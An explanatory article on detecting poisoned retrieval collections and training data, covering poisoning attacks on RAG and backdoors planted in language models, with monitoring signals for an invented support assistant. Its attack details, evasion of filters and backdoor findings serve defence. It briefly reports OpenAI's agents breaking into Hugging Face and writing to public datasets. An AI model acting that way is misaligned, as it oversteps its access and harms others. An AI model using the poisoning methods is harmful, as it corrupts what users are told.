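# Detecting poisoned retrieval collections and externally writable training data

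## How documents reach a retrieval collection and a training job

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a store of documents, and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. An organisation can then change what the model draws on by changing the documents, with no retraining. Training is slower and changes the model itself. A developer assembles examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model reproduces the patterns in them. With either method, someone who can write to the documents or the examples can influence what the model tells its users without direct access to the model. Defenders watch for this partly by tracking what a store of documents contains and who can change it.

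Poisoning, in its broad sense, means adding, altering or deleting data so that a model gives the answers an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "data poisoning" only when attackers control some of the training data. It uses "resource control" when they can modify the documents or web pages that a model reads at runtime. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge poisoning" when malicious content enters a retrieval system before the search takes place. The broad sense is more useful to a defender because the same support ticket can end up in both a search index and a training set.

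### The running example

The running example is an invented company that sells network equipment. Its support assistant searches a collection of 100,000 documents from four sources. A collection is the set of documents that a RAG system searches, along with their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and metadata. A source is a place the company copies documents or training examples from, such as a storage bucket, wiki, ticket system or website.

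| Source | Documents | Share of collection | Additions in a normal week | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual pages | 60,000 | 60% | 300 | 30% |
| Resolved support tickets | 25,000 | 25% | 550 | 55% |
| Staff wiki pages | 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| Partner uploads | 5,000 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| Total | 100,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

The "share of collection" column shows the collection's composition by source. Composition can also be broken down by author, document type, topic or age group. Churn is the ordinary flow of additions, edits and deletions, but the table covers only additions, at 1% of the collection a week. A baseline is the earlier period or snapshot that a monitor compares with the present data.

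Even a normal week changes the composition slightly, because tickets make up a quarter of the collection but more than half of the new documents. After one such week without deletions, tickets account for 25,550 of 101,000 documents, or 25.3%, and the share of manuals falls to 59.7%. A monitor based on fixed shares would therefore be slightly wrong every week.

### From a ticket to the prompt

Suppose a customer writes that her router drops its connection after an update. A support agent replies with a fix and marks the ticket as resolved. The customer wrote part of that ticket.

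A connector is a program that logs in to a source and copies its documents. According to *Turning data into a knowledge base*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's Bedrock service has connectors for storage buckets, the Confluence wiki, Google Drive, OneDrive and SharePoint, as well as a web crawler, so internal files and the open web can enter a collection by the same mechanism. A parser then extracts the text, a splitter cuts it into chunks whose size the operator can tune, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, and the service writes the vectors to an index. Some systems index word frequencies instead of vectors, or keep both, as *Confundo* (2026) explains.

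Retrieval systems store metadata alongside the vectors or in a separate database. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) illustrates a production system with a query that filters on the owning customer, the date of the last update, the category and the permitted users. Fields like these make it possible to compute the collection's composition. If nobody recorded the source or author at ingestion, anyone who later wants the shares by source or author has to guess them from the text.

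When a user asks a question, an embedding model turns it into a vector, the system finds the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it, and those chunks go into the prompt beside the question, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* explains. The number of chunks is k, hence "top-k". It is five both in Budigi and Sirigiri's query and in the default setting of *ToxicRAG* (2026), an experimental paper on poisoning. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates by how directly they answer the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that a chunk that scored high on similarity can drop out during reranking. The remaining chunks reach the language model in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

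A poisoned document affects an answer only if one of its chunks makes the top k. When k is 5 and the collection holds 100,000 documents, that chunk is a fifth of the evidence for the answer, though its document is only one hundred-thousandth of the collection. Monitoring the collection's composition therefore shows a document's share but not its influence on answers. The shares also change if chunks are counted instead of documents, because a long manual page yields many chunks and a short ticket perhaps one.

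The collection keeps up with its sources by syncing. AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* describes an incremental sync that skips unchanged documents, ingests new ones, reprocesses changed ones from parsing onwards, and removes from the vector store those no longer in the source. A monitor can therefore count churn at each sync. However, AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* describes how an operator can add, update or delete documents in the index without a sync, for storage buckets and custom sources. A monitor that counted only sync jobs would miss those changes.

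*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes many RAG deployments as having sources known in advance, limited write access and usually one retrieval per query. The invented assistant fits that description at the level of its index, where only the connectors and a few administrators can write. It fits much less well once the ticket system is included, because any customer can open a ticket and the connector will copy it into the index. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, name a ticket system among the ways a document can enter a knowledge base from outside.

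### From the same ticket to a trained model

Once a month the invented company also exports its resolved tickets to a fine-tuning job, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The export script turns the router ticket into a training example, with the customer's message as the input and the agent's reply as the output to imitate. Filters then drop duplicates, tickets with personal data and replies that customers rated poorly. The company saves what is left as a snapshot, a dated copy that no longer changes, and the training run reads that copy. Customers' text therefore reaches training through a job whose designers may have thought of the tickets as internal data.

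A single ticket makes up a different share of the training examples than of the collection. Four normal weeks produce about 2,200 new tickets, so if each export holds only new ones, a single ticket is roughly one example in 2,200.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses much more data than the later stages. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Developers collect this much text by scraping many public sources, and people can review only a small fraction of it. The later stages use small, high-quality sets of human-written responses and comparisons, but some of these projects deliberately recruit many contributors, so more people can write to the data.

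Export and snapshot are separate steps because the data can change between them. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the publisher compiles the list and before a developer downloads the pages. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if the content changes, and that downloaders check their copies against them. A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as what the publisher saw, but not that the text was harmless. If the customer had planted something in the router ticket before it was hashed, the hash would still match. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that finding poisoned data to filter out of a large corpus may be very difficult.

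### What deletion undoes

Now suppose the router ticket does contain a planted falsehood, and a support agent notices it three weeks later.

Deleting the ticket from the collection solves the problem there, because no search can return its chunks once they are out of the index. But removing a file from a Bedrock source leaves the vector store unchanged until the next sync, and AWS also offers a "Retain" policy that keeps the embeddings in the store even after an administrator deletes the data source. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a mean gap of 3.54 milliseconds between metadata updates and vector updates in a simulated two-part system with 50,000 documents. That gap is negligible compared with the wait for a daily or weekly sync, so the sync schedule largely determines how long a bad document stays available after its removal at the source.

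Stored answers can also remain in use after the document is deleted. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the semantic cache, which saves questions with their answers and returns a saved answer when a later user asks nearly the same question. The cache can keep returning an answer based on the poisoned ticket until the operator clears it, so they recommend discarding every cached answer that cites a deleted document.

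None of this changes a model that has already been trained. If an export ran during those three weeks, the ticket has already altered the weights, and deleting the original doesn't undo that. In their inventory of what a generative system stores, Darapaneni and colleagues say that an erasure request can't be met for fine-tuned weights without retraining or "machine unlearning". Vassilev and colleagues distinguish exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining without the offending records, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version of the model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to cancel the records' influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone.

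Both forms were developed for privacy requests, where the operator knows exactly which records to remove. In a poisoning investigation, the operator rarely knows this. *Potion* (2024) points out that even full retraining fails if the investigators found only some of the poison, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the rest. Its experiments used image classifiers with between 0.2% and 2% of the data poisoned, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. The same problem applies to them, but how strongly the remaining poison affects a given model has to be tested. Approximate methods may fail even when all the poison has been found. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the records to forget consisted entirely of poison, and existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour.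 Further training does not reliably remove it either. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger) survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

The two kinds of monitoring therefore have different deadlines. An alarm about the collection is still useful a week late because it stops further harm, but an alarm about training data needs to come before the run reads the snapshot. If the support team closes a ticket the day before the monthly export, there is one day to catch it.

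### Success rates and error rates

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. *ToxicRAG* uses a typical scoring method. For each dataset, it samples 100 target questions and adds one poisoned document per question to a shared index. A judge model then receives the question, the clean answer, the answer after poisoning and the attacker's target, and returns yes or no. The success rate is the share of yes verdicts in a single run, reported with no uncertainty interval. For 100 yes-or-no outcomes, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, and the judge's mistakes add to this. Xu and colleagues caution that headline rates from different papers can't be ranked directly, because the studies differ in what the attacker knows, how much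 the attacker may insert and what counts as success.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious items that it misses. Suppose a detector examines each new document in the invented collection, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 25%. In a normal week it flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless arrivals, and a reviewer reads all 10. In a week when an attacker also adds 20 documents, it catches 15 and misses 5. Whether missing 5 is tolerable depends on whether they rank in the top k for questions that people ask. For an alarm on the whole collection, each item is a week or a snapshot instead of a document, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean about one false alarm every two years with weekly checks.

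### The two monitoring questions

Most published defences act late in the pipeline. Xu and colleagues classify 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that start by planting content before retrieval. Only four of the 56 defence papers they classify focus on that stage, by controlling what enters the collection or tracing harm back to it. These papers come from a selection in which experts chose 132 of 552 eligible works and then added three, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But the selection probably doesn't explain a gap this large, and Xu and colleagues call for more work on admission, provenance, monitoring and remediation.

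An operator monitoring documents as they enter the pipeline needs to know whether the collection has changed abruptly and who can write to its sources. Detecting an abrupt change requires a baseline and a count of documents added, changed and removed, and it is possible only after someone has written something. The operator can list the sources and their write permissions before any attack. For both the search index and the fine-tuning job at the invented company, the people who can write include every customer who can open a ticket.

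## What different poisoning attacks change in the data

A customer can poison the invented company's collection by opening a ticket, a partner by uploading a file, and an administrator by editing a connector's settings. Each leaves different traces. The company can look for them in the document counts, each source's share of the collection, the embeddings, and the write log, which records the account and time of every addition, edit and deletion.

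The attack measurements below all come from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers poisoned their own copies of public datasets or models they trained themselves. The measurements show what an attacker could achieve under the stated conditions, but not how often anyone attempts such attacks on working systems.

### Bulk insertion

The easiest attack to notice adds so many documents that the collection's composition changes. If a partner's account uploads 1,000 extra files in one week, partner uploads might rise from 50 to 1,050, and from 5% to 52.5% of that week's additions. Their share of the whole collection rises only from 5% to 5.9%, so the change is much easier to detect in the weekly additions.

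If all 1,000 files concern one subject, their embeddings form a dense new group, but if they cover the same range of subjects as the rest of the collection, the overall distribution hardly changes. The write log shows one account with 21 times its normal activity, unless the attacker has spread the uploads over many accounts or weeks.

An attacker who wants to affect hundreds of questions may need to add many documents. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five poisoned documents per test question to two small benchmark collections, SciFact (5,183 documents, 300 questions) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents, 323 questions). The poisoned documents made up 22% of the enlarged SciFact collection and 31% of the enlarged NFCorpus collection, shares that almost any monitor of a collection's composition would notice.

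### A few documents for each target question

Sung and colleagues also attacked one question at a time, adding only that question's five poisoned documents to the collection. These made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus. They measured the damage with nDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is highest when the most relevant documents come first in the top ten. The results below are for a hybrid search, which merges a keyword ranking with a ranking by meaning.

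| Condition | SciFact: poisoned share | SciFact: nDCG@10 | NFCorpus: poisoned share | NFCorpus: nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean collection | 0% | 0.465 | 0% | 0.267 |
| Five documents for one question | 0.10% | 0.183 | 0.14% | 0.160 |
| Five documents for every question | 22.45% | 0.138 | 30.77% | 0.138 |

Most of the damage to search results was already present when a tenth of a percent of the collection was poisoned. On SciFact, the top ten results contained an average of 5.00 poisoned documents with one question targeted and 6.34 with all of them targeted, although the poisoned share of the collection was more than 200 times larger in the second case. These figures describe only search results. In the one-question condition, 55% of SciFact questions still had a relevant document in the top ten, so a language model might have answered some of them correctly.

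An older experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), did measure answers. The researchers added five texts per target question to collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, targeting ten questions at a time until they had covered 100 per collection. Their attacker could not read the collection or query either the search model or the language model. Across eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the attack success rate was 88% to 99%. With a collection of 21 million passages, it was 94% to 100%. For that last test, which they call a real-world scenario, the researchers built the chatbot themselves from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

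Fifty poisoned texts make up about 0.002% of a collection of 2.7 million. At the invented company, five poisoned tickets would raise the week's new tickets from 550 to 555, well within normal variation. The attack would be visible in the counts only if the attacker targeted many questions. Targeting 100 questions, for example, would take 500 tickets and nearly double the week's total.

The text itself contains better evidence of poisoning. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, poisoned texts filled between 89% and 100% of the top five results for the target questions, and a text has to resemble a question closely to rank that high. Simpler defenses did not help much. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because no two planted texts were identical. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, did not separate planted texts from clean ones, because a language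 model had written the planted ones fluently. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only to between 79% and 93%.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a filter for this resemblance. A small language model drafts an answer from each retrieved text separately. The filter then finds the words in the text that match the question or the draft answer and computes

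frequency density = total occurrences of matching words ÷ number of distinct words in the text.

Texts that score above a threshold never reach the main model. Edemacu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned system, but they designed the measure around *PoisonedRAG*'s texts, and an attacker who knows about it could write differently. The measure also requires a question, so it can't find a poisoned document before someone asks about its subject. It is poorly suited to a support collection, because a good resolved ticket repeats the customer's problem and then answers it in a few words.

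Sung and colleagues tested a cruder filter that rejects any document containing at least 95% of the question's words, with rare words weighted more heavily. It removed every planted document that repeated the full question. But it also lowered search scores when there was no attack, from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. The drop was larger on NFCorpus probably because the questions there average only two or three usable words and many legitimate documents contain all of them. The filter was also easy to avoid. Planted documents that shared only four words with the question still reached the top ten results for 78% of SciFact questions.

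### One document per question

*PoisonedRAG* works best when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones in the top k. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that an attacker often needs only one planted text. They had a language model judge the top five texts for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. For most questions, fewer than three texts supported the right answer, so a single poisoned text seldom appears alongside four or five that agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack, CorruptRAG, outperformed earlier ones when limited to one poisoned text, and that it evaded four defences.

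*ToxicRAG* compares several attacks, each using one document, on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These models are newer than the ones Zou and colleagues used.

| Attack, limited to one document per question | Range of success rates |
|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 22% to 46% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 28% to 58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 55% to 77% |
| ToxicRAG | 61% to 91% |

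The first row does not show whether newer models resist the 2024 attack, because the number of planted documents fell from five to one, and the collections, search model and scoring method also changed. Zou and colleagues found that success increases with the number of planted texts until they fill the top k search results. The four models are also much smaller than those behind current commercial assistants, so the table is a poor guide to how well the attacks would work against those assistants.

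The collections in this comparison were very small. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed the 100 poisoned documents with only 115 to 127 clean passages, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. The share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 clean passages. ToxicRAG had its lowest success rate on MS-MARCO, 61% to 63%, but the questions also differ between datasets, so collection size may not explain the drop. In a separate test that enlarged the HotpotQA collection to as many as 100,000 clean documents, ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than CorruptRAG's, though each result came from a single run. One document can be enough for some questions, but the 91% figure is not a good estimate for a large collection.

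Sung and colleagues found evidence that the retrieval half of the attack can work. One planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact question and for 89% of NFCorpus questions.

In the invented collection, this attack turns 1,000 weekly additions into 1,001, and the new document's vector lies among those of others on the same subject, as a genuine document's would. Rank is also a limited signal. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG changed far more answers than PoisonedRAG, but a poisoned document ranked first for 47% of questions under ToxicRAG and 90% under PoisonedRAG. (These figures count any poisoned document, including ones meant for other questions.) The remaining signal is the content, since CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG documents both present the accepted answer as out of date and the attacker's answer as its replacement. A monitor could look for a lone document that contradicts several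 older ones, but it would also flag an honest notice about new router firmware.

### Hub documents

The attacks described so far require the attacker to guess what users will ask. A hub document avoids this because a search returns it for an unusually large share of queries. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that the geometry of embeddings makes artificial hubs possible.

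Suppose the stored vectors vary independently around a common centre, with a total variance of m across all dimensions. The expected squared distance between two vectors is 2m, but the expected squared distance from a vector to the centre is about m. Because embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, actual distances stay close to these averages. A point at the centre is therefore nearer to a typical vector than that vector's real neighbours are, and almost no genuine document lies there.

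The advantage fades as a collection grows, because a genuine vector is more likely to lie closer than the centre, but it persists inside small clusters of related documents. Li and colleagues found that in clusters of about 100 vectors, the cluster's centre was the nearest neighbour by ordinary distance for more than 84% of vectors, at every collection size they tried up to 100,000.

They then planted vectors near cluster centres, equal in number to 1% of the collection. Under exact search, at least one planted vector reached the top ten for 46% to 94% of queries, depending on the dataset and embedding model. On average, planted vectors took up 30% to 77% of the top ten. On HotpotQA, a question-answering system's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell from 51.8 to 37.0.

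Li and colleagues describe this as a small number of vectors, but 1% of HotpotQA's 5.2 million texts is about 52,000. In the invented collection, 1% would be 1,000 texts, as many as arrive in a normal week, so a count of additions would reveal the attack unless the attacker spread them out over time. The embeddings would also reveal it, because new vectors would appear in places where genuine ones are rare. How easily a filter can detect these vectors depends on where the attacker puts them. One published filter flagged 98.3% of planted vectors when the attacker had worked from the collection's own embeddings, but 13.5% when the attacker had used public sets of questions.

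The attack also needs unusual access. A customer who opens a ticket supplies only text, and the embedding model computes the vector, so the customer can't choose its location directly. The attacker has to write vectors to the index, or publish a dataset with ready-made embeddings that an operator then imports. Either way, the attacker chooses the vector, and the text attached to it need not match. Li and colleagues point out that re-embedding the whole collection with a new model would remove the planted vectors but require a lot of computation. A spot check should require much less. If 1% of vectors are planted, a random sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one, and re-embedding its text with the original model would produce a vector different from the stored one.

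Ordinary additions to the collection do not quickly displace the planted vectors from the top results. When Li and colleagues added unrelated documents equal to half the original collection, the planted vectors' share of the top ten fell by only 1% on MS-MARCO and was still 33% on HotpotQA. The invented company, which adds 1% a week, would take about a year to add that many documents.

### Edits, deletions and repointed sources

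In all of these retrieval experiments, the attacker can only add to the collection. An attacker who can edit or delete entries leaves a different pattern, which we can work out from the running example.

Suppose a partner changes one voltage in an installation guide. The collection still has 100,000 documents, and partner uploads are still 5% of it. The guide's embedding may hardly move, because one changed digit makes little difference to the meaning of a long chunk. The edit adds an entry to the write log and changes the document's hash and last-update date, but so does correcting a typing error. Only a comparison of the old and new text distinguishes the voltage change from a correction.

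Deletion can require just as few changes. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than three supporting texts in the top five for most questions, so removing two or three correct documents might leave a question with no good source in its usual results. An outdated manual page would then take their place, even though the attacker added no text. In a week with 1,000 additions and three malicious deletions, the collection grows by 997, which looks normal. The company would have to count additions and deletions separately, and even then three deletions could be easy to miss. Deletion can also strengthen another attack. In the hub experiments, removing clean vectors slightly increased the share of planted ones in the results.

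Repointing means changing a connector's settings so that it reads from a different place, such as a storage bucket the attacker controls. If the attacker replaces 5,000 partner documents with 5,000 unrelated ones, the embeddings change abruptly. A more careful attacker copies the original bucket and alters ten files. The total stays at 100,000 documents, and if the company labels documents with the connector's name, the share labelled "partner uploads" stays at 5%. The sync log might show 5,000 removals and 5,000 additions, or only ten edits, depending on how the connector recognises documents it has already seen. The only dependable trace is the change to the settings, which many systems record in an administrative log rather than the log of document writes.

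Similar attacks target training data. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a web address after a dataset's publisher has listed it. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits content just before a scheduled snapshot. Neither attack has to change the number of records.

### Poisoned training data

A poisoned training example only has to be present while the training run reads the data. Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them seem harder to poison. To control 0.1% of the data for a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would need to supply 260 million tokens.

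In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and the rest, all at the two smallest sizes, on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. These documents were designed to train in a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger and write normally otherwise.

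The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but was no harder to poison.

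Gibberish is easy to measure, but it would mostly help someone who wanted to disrupt a service, so Souly and colleagues also tested two other backdoors in smaller experiments. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other, added during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. In both, the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their percentage of the training data. For Llama, this held even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000, and the same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

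The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching model. The study also does not show that 250 documents can plant a false fact that appears in everyday answers, because each backdoor depended on a trigger. More complicated behaviour might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger ones is an extrapolation, although nothing in the trend from 600 million parameters upwards suggests that the result would not hold.

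The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, so their work does not show whether an outsider could. The number of documents needed does not appear to be the obstacle, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulated Wikipedia text could make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

The figure of 250 comes from pretraining and does not establish how many poisoned tickets the invented company's monthly fine-tuning job could tolerate. It does show that poisoning can be easier to notice in a small dataset. If 250 poisoned tickets entered an export that normally has 2,200, they would make up about 10% of the examples and add nine tickets a day to the usual 79. The same number of documents would not measurably change the composition of a web-scale corpus.

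### Why the count often matters more than the percentage

In retrieval, a poisoned chunk's share of the evidence depends on k, the number of chunks retrieved, and not on the size of the collection. Adding a million documents about other subjects would shrink the attacker's percentage of the collection but would not change the evidence for the target question. Correct documents on the same subject do make a difference. When Zou and colleagues raised k above the five texts they had planted, clean texts filled the remaining places and the attack's success rate fell.

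The explanation is less certain for training, which has no top k. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, however much clean text comes in between. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. A third likely reason is that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so clean examples hardly ever train the model to respond to it differently.

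Hub attacks are a partial exception. Li and colleagues scaled the number of planted vectors with the collection, so their results do not show that a fixed number would work at any size. Scaling makes sense because a hub attack targets every subject at once, and larger collections tend to cover more subjects.

A threshold set as a percentage lets more extra documents through as a collection grows. If an alarm goes off when a source's share changes by one percentage point, an attacker can add roughly 1,000 documents from that source to a collection of 100,000 without triggering it. In a collection of 10 million, the attacker can add roughly 100,000, enough to plant five documents for each of 20,000 questions.

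The table applies each attack to the invented collection in a week that would normally bring 1,000 additions. The last row covers four weeks, the period of one training export.

| Attack | Document counts | Source shares | Embeddings | Write log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk insertion of 1,000 partner files | Additions double | Partner share of additions goes from 5% to 52.5%, and of the collection from 5% to 5.9% | A dense new group if the files share a subject | A burst from one account, or many small ones |
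| Five tickets for one target question | 1,005 additions | Ticket share of additions goes from 55.0% to 55.2% | Five vectors close to each other and to one question | Five ordinary additions, perhaps from linked accounts |
| One ticket for one target question | 1,001 additions | No visible change | One vector among others on its subject | One ordinary addition |
| Hub vectors equal to 1% of the collection | Additions double | Depends on the source label the attacker attaches | New vectors where genuine ones are rare, which may not match their own text | Direct writes to the index, or an imported dataset |
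| Edit in place | No change | No change | One vector moves, perhaps very little | One edit and a new hash |
| Deletion of three correct documents | Three deletions, easily hidden by net growth | No visible change | A small gap around one subject | Three deletions |
| Partner source repointed to an altered copy | Same total, possibly with 5,000 removals and 5,000 additions | No change if the label is the connector's name | Only the altered documents move | A change in the connector's settings |
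| 250 poisoned tickets in a training export | 2,450 new tickets in place of 2,200 | Ticket share of additions goes from 55.0% to 57.6% | Possibly a group of tickets with an unusual phrase in common | About nine extra tickets a day |

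## What makes a data source externally writable

Every attack in the table above needs someone who can change what the company copies. A source is externally writable if at least one person who can change it is outside the group the company trusts to decide what the model reads or learns.

Let T be the trusted group, and let W(t) be everyone who, at time t, can add, alter or delete content that the pipeline will later copy. The source is externally writable if W(t) includes anyone outside T at any time before the copy. This definition applies to both training runs, where exposure ends with the snapshot, and retrieval collections, where it lasts as long as the connector keeps syncing. OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, recommends in its guidance *Development-time threats* that training-data controls also be applied to RAG repositories, because both kinds of data determine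 the model's behaviour.

A data source is externally writable if people outside the organization can add to or change its contents, regardless of who can read it or where it is hosted. Anyone can read the invented company's manual pages on its website, but only its technical writers can change them. Any customer can write a support ticket, though only staff can read it. The company might rent its wiki from a cloud provider and let only staff edit it, while running the ticket system in its own building.

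Low quality is a separate problem from external writability. An old wiki page that no outsider could edit may be full of honest mistakes, and a partner's well-edited guide may contain one deliberate falsehood. The difference matters for training because models tolerate a lot of random error. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can still cause specific mistakes. A filter that improves average quality may therefore leave the dangerous items in place.

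### Four routes to write access

Some outsiders have direct permission to write. For example, a partner's account may be able to upload files to a company's storage bucket, and a contractor may be able to edit its wiki. These outsiders are the easiest to find because the data store's permissions list their accounts, although cloud permission rules can be hard to interpret.

A customer who opens a ticket has no permissions on the ticket database. The ticket application writes the record with its own account, so the database's permissions list only that trusted program, not the people whose words it stores. Product reviews, file uploads and feedback buttons work the same way. Feedback can also remove data, because the company's export script drops replies that customers rated poorly. A customer can keep a correct reply out of the training data by giving it the lowest rating.

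Someone with neither kind of access may still be able to act through an account or system that has it, for example by using a stolen password. Similarly, if a nightly job copies a shared folder into the bucket, everyone who can write to the folder can also write to the bucket.

An outsider can also gain control of a source after the company has approved it. Domain registrations expire, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and answer requests for the old pages. The company's own permissions stay the same when this happens. Similarly, if a partner is sold to another company, the new owner decides who can write to the source.

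### Hard cases

A private bucket that receives files from a public web form is externally writable, because the form's program stores whatever the public sends. An audit of the bucket's settings would find nothing wrong, since they may block every outside account.

Whether a wiki that all staff can edit is externally writable depends on who belongs to T, the group the company trusts to decide what its assistant tells customers. The wiki is not externally writable if T includes every employee. If T includes only the documentation team, the wiki is externally writable because sales staff can also edit it. The company therefore has to write down who is in T before it can classify its sources.

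A company that uses a partner's connector can't list the people in W(t). If the connector reads from the partner's own storage, W(t) includes everyone who can write there, perhaps even the partner's customers. The company should treat the source as externally writable even if it trusts the partner's management. W(t) also includes anyone who can change the connector's settings, because they can point it at a different source.

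Anyone can download a typical dataset from a public hub such as Hugging Face, but only the owner's account and accounts the owner authorises should be able to change it. The owner is still outside the downloading company's trusted group, so the dataset is externally writable until the company saves a copy of a fixed version. Anyone who stole credentials with write access could also change the dataset. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing datasets. But OpenAI states in its technical report that its agents held exposed user credentials with write access and put data into public dataset repositories.

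A Wikipedia snapshot comes from an externally writable source because almost anyone could edit the articles until they were copied. Checking permissions on the finished file would not reveal this, because nobody can edit the file after publication.

### Split-view poisoning

Most research on poisoned training data assumed that an attacker already controlled part of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money could gain that control over datasets that developers use.

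Many large image datasets contain only web addresses, each with a caption or label. Their publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each developer downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years later. "Split-view" refers to the difference between the image the publisher saw at an address and the one the developer receives. The attacker can change what an address returns, but not the list or the captions.

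The researchers measured how many addresses an outsider could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale, leaving out domains that a speculator already owned. The last column below gives the share of each dataset hosted on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total.

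| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
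| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |

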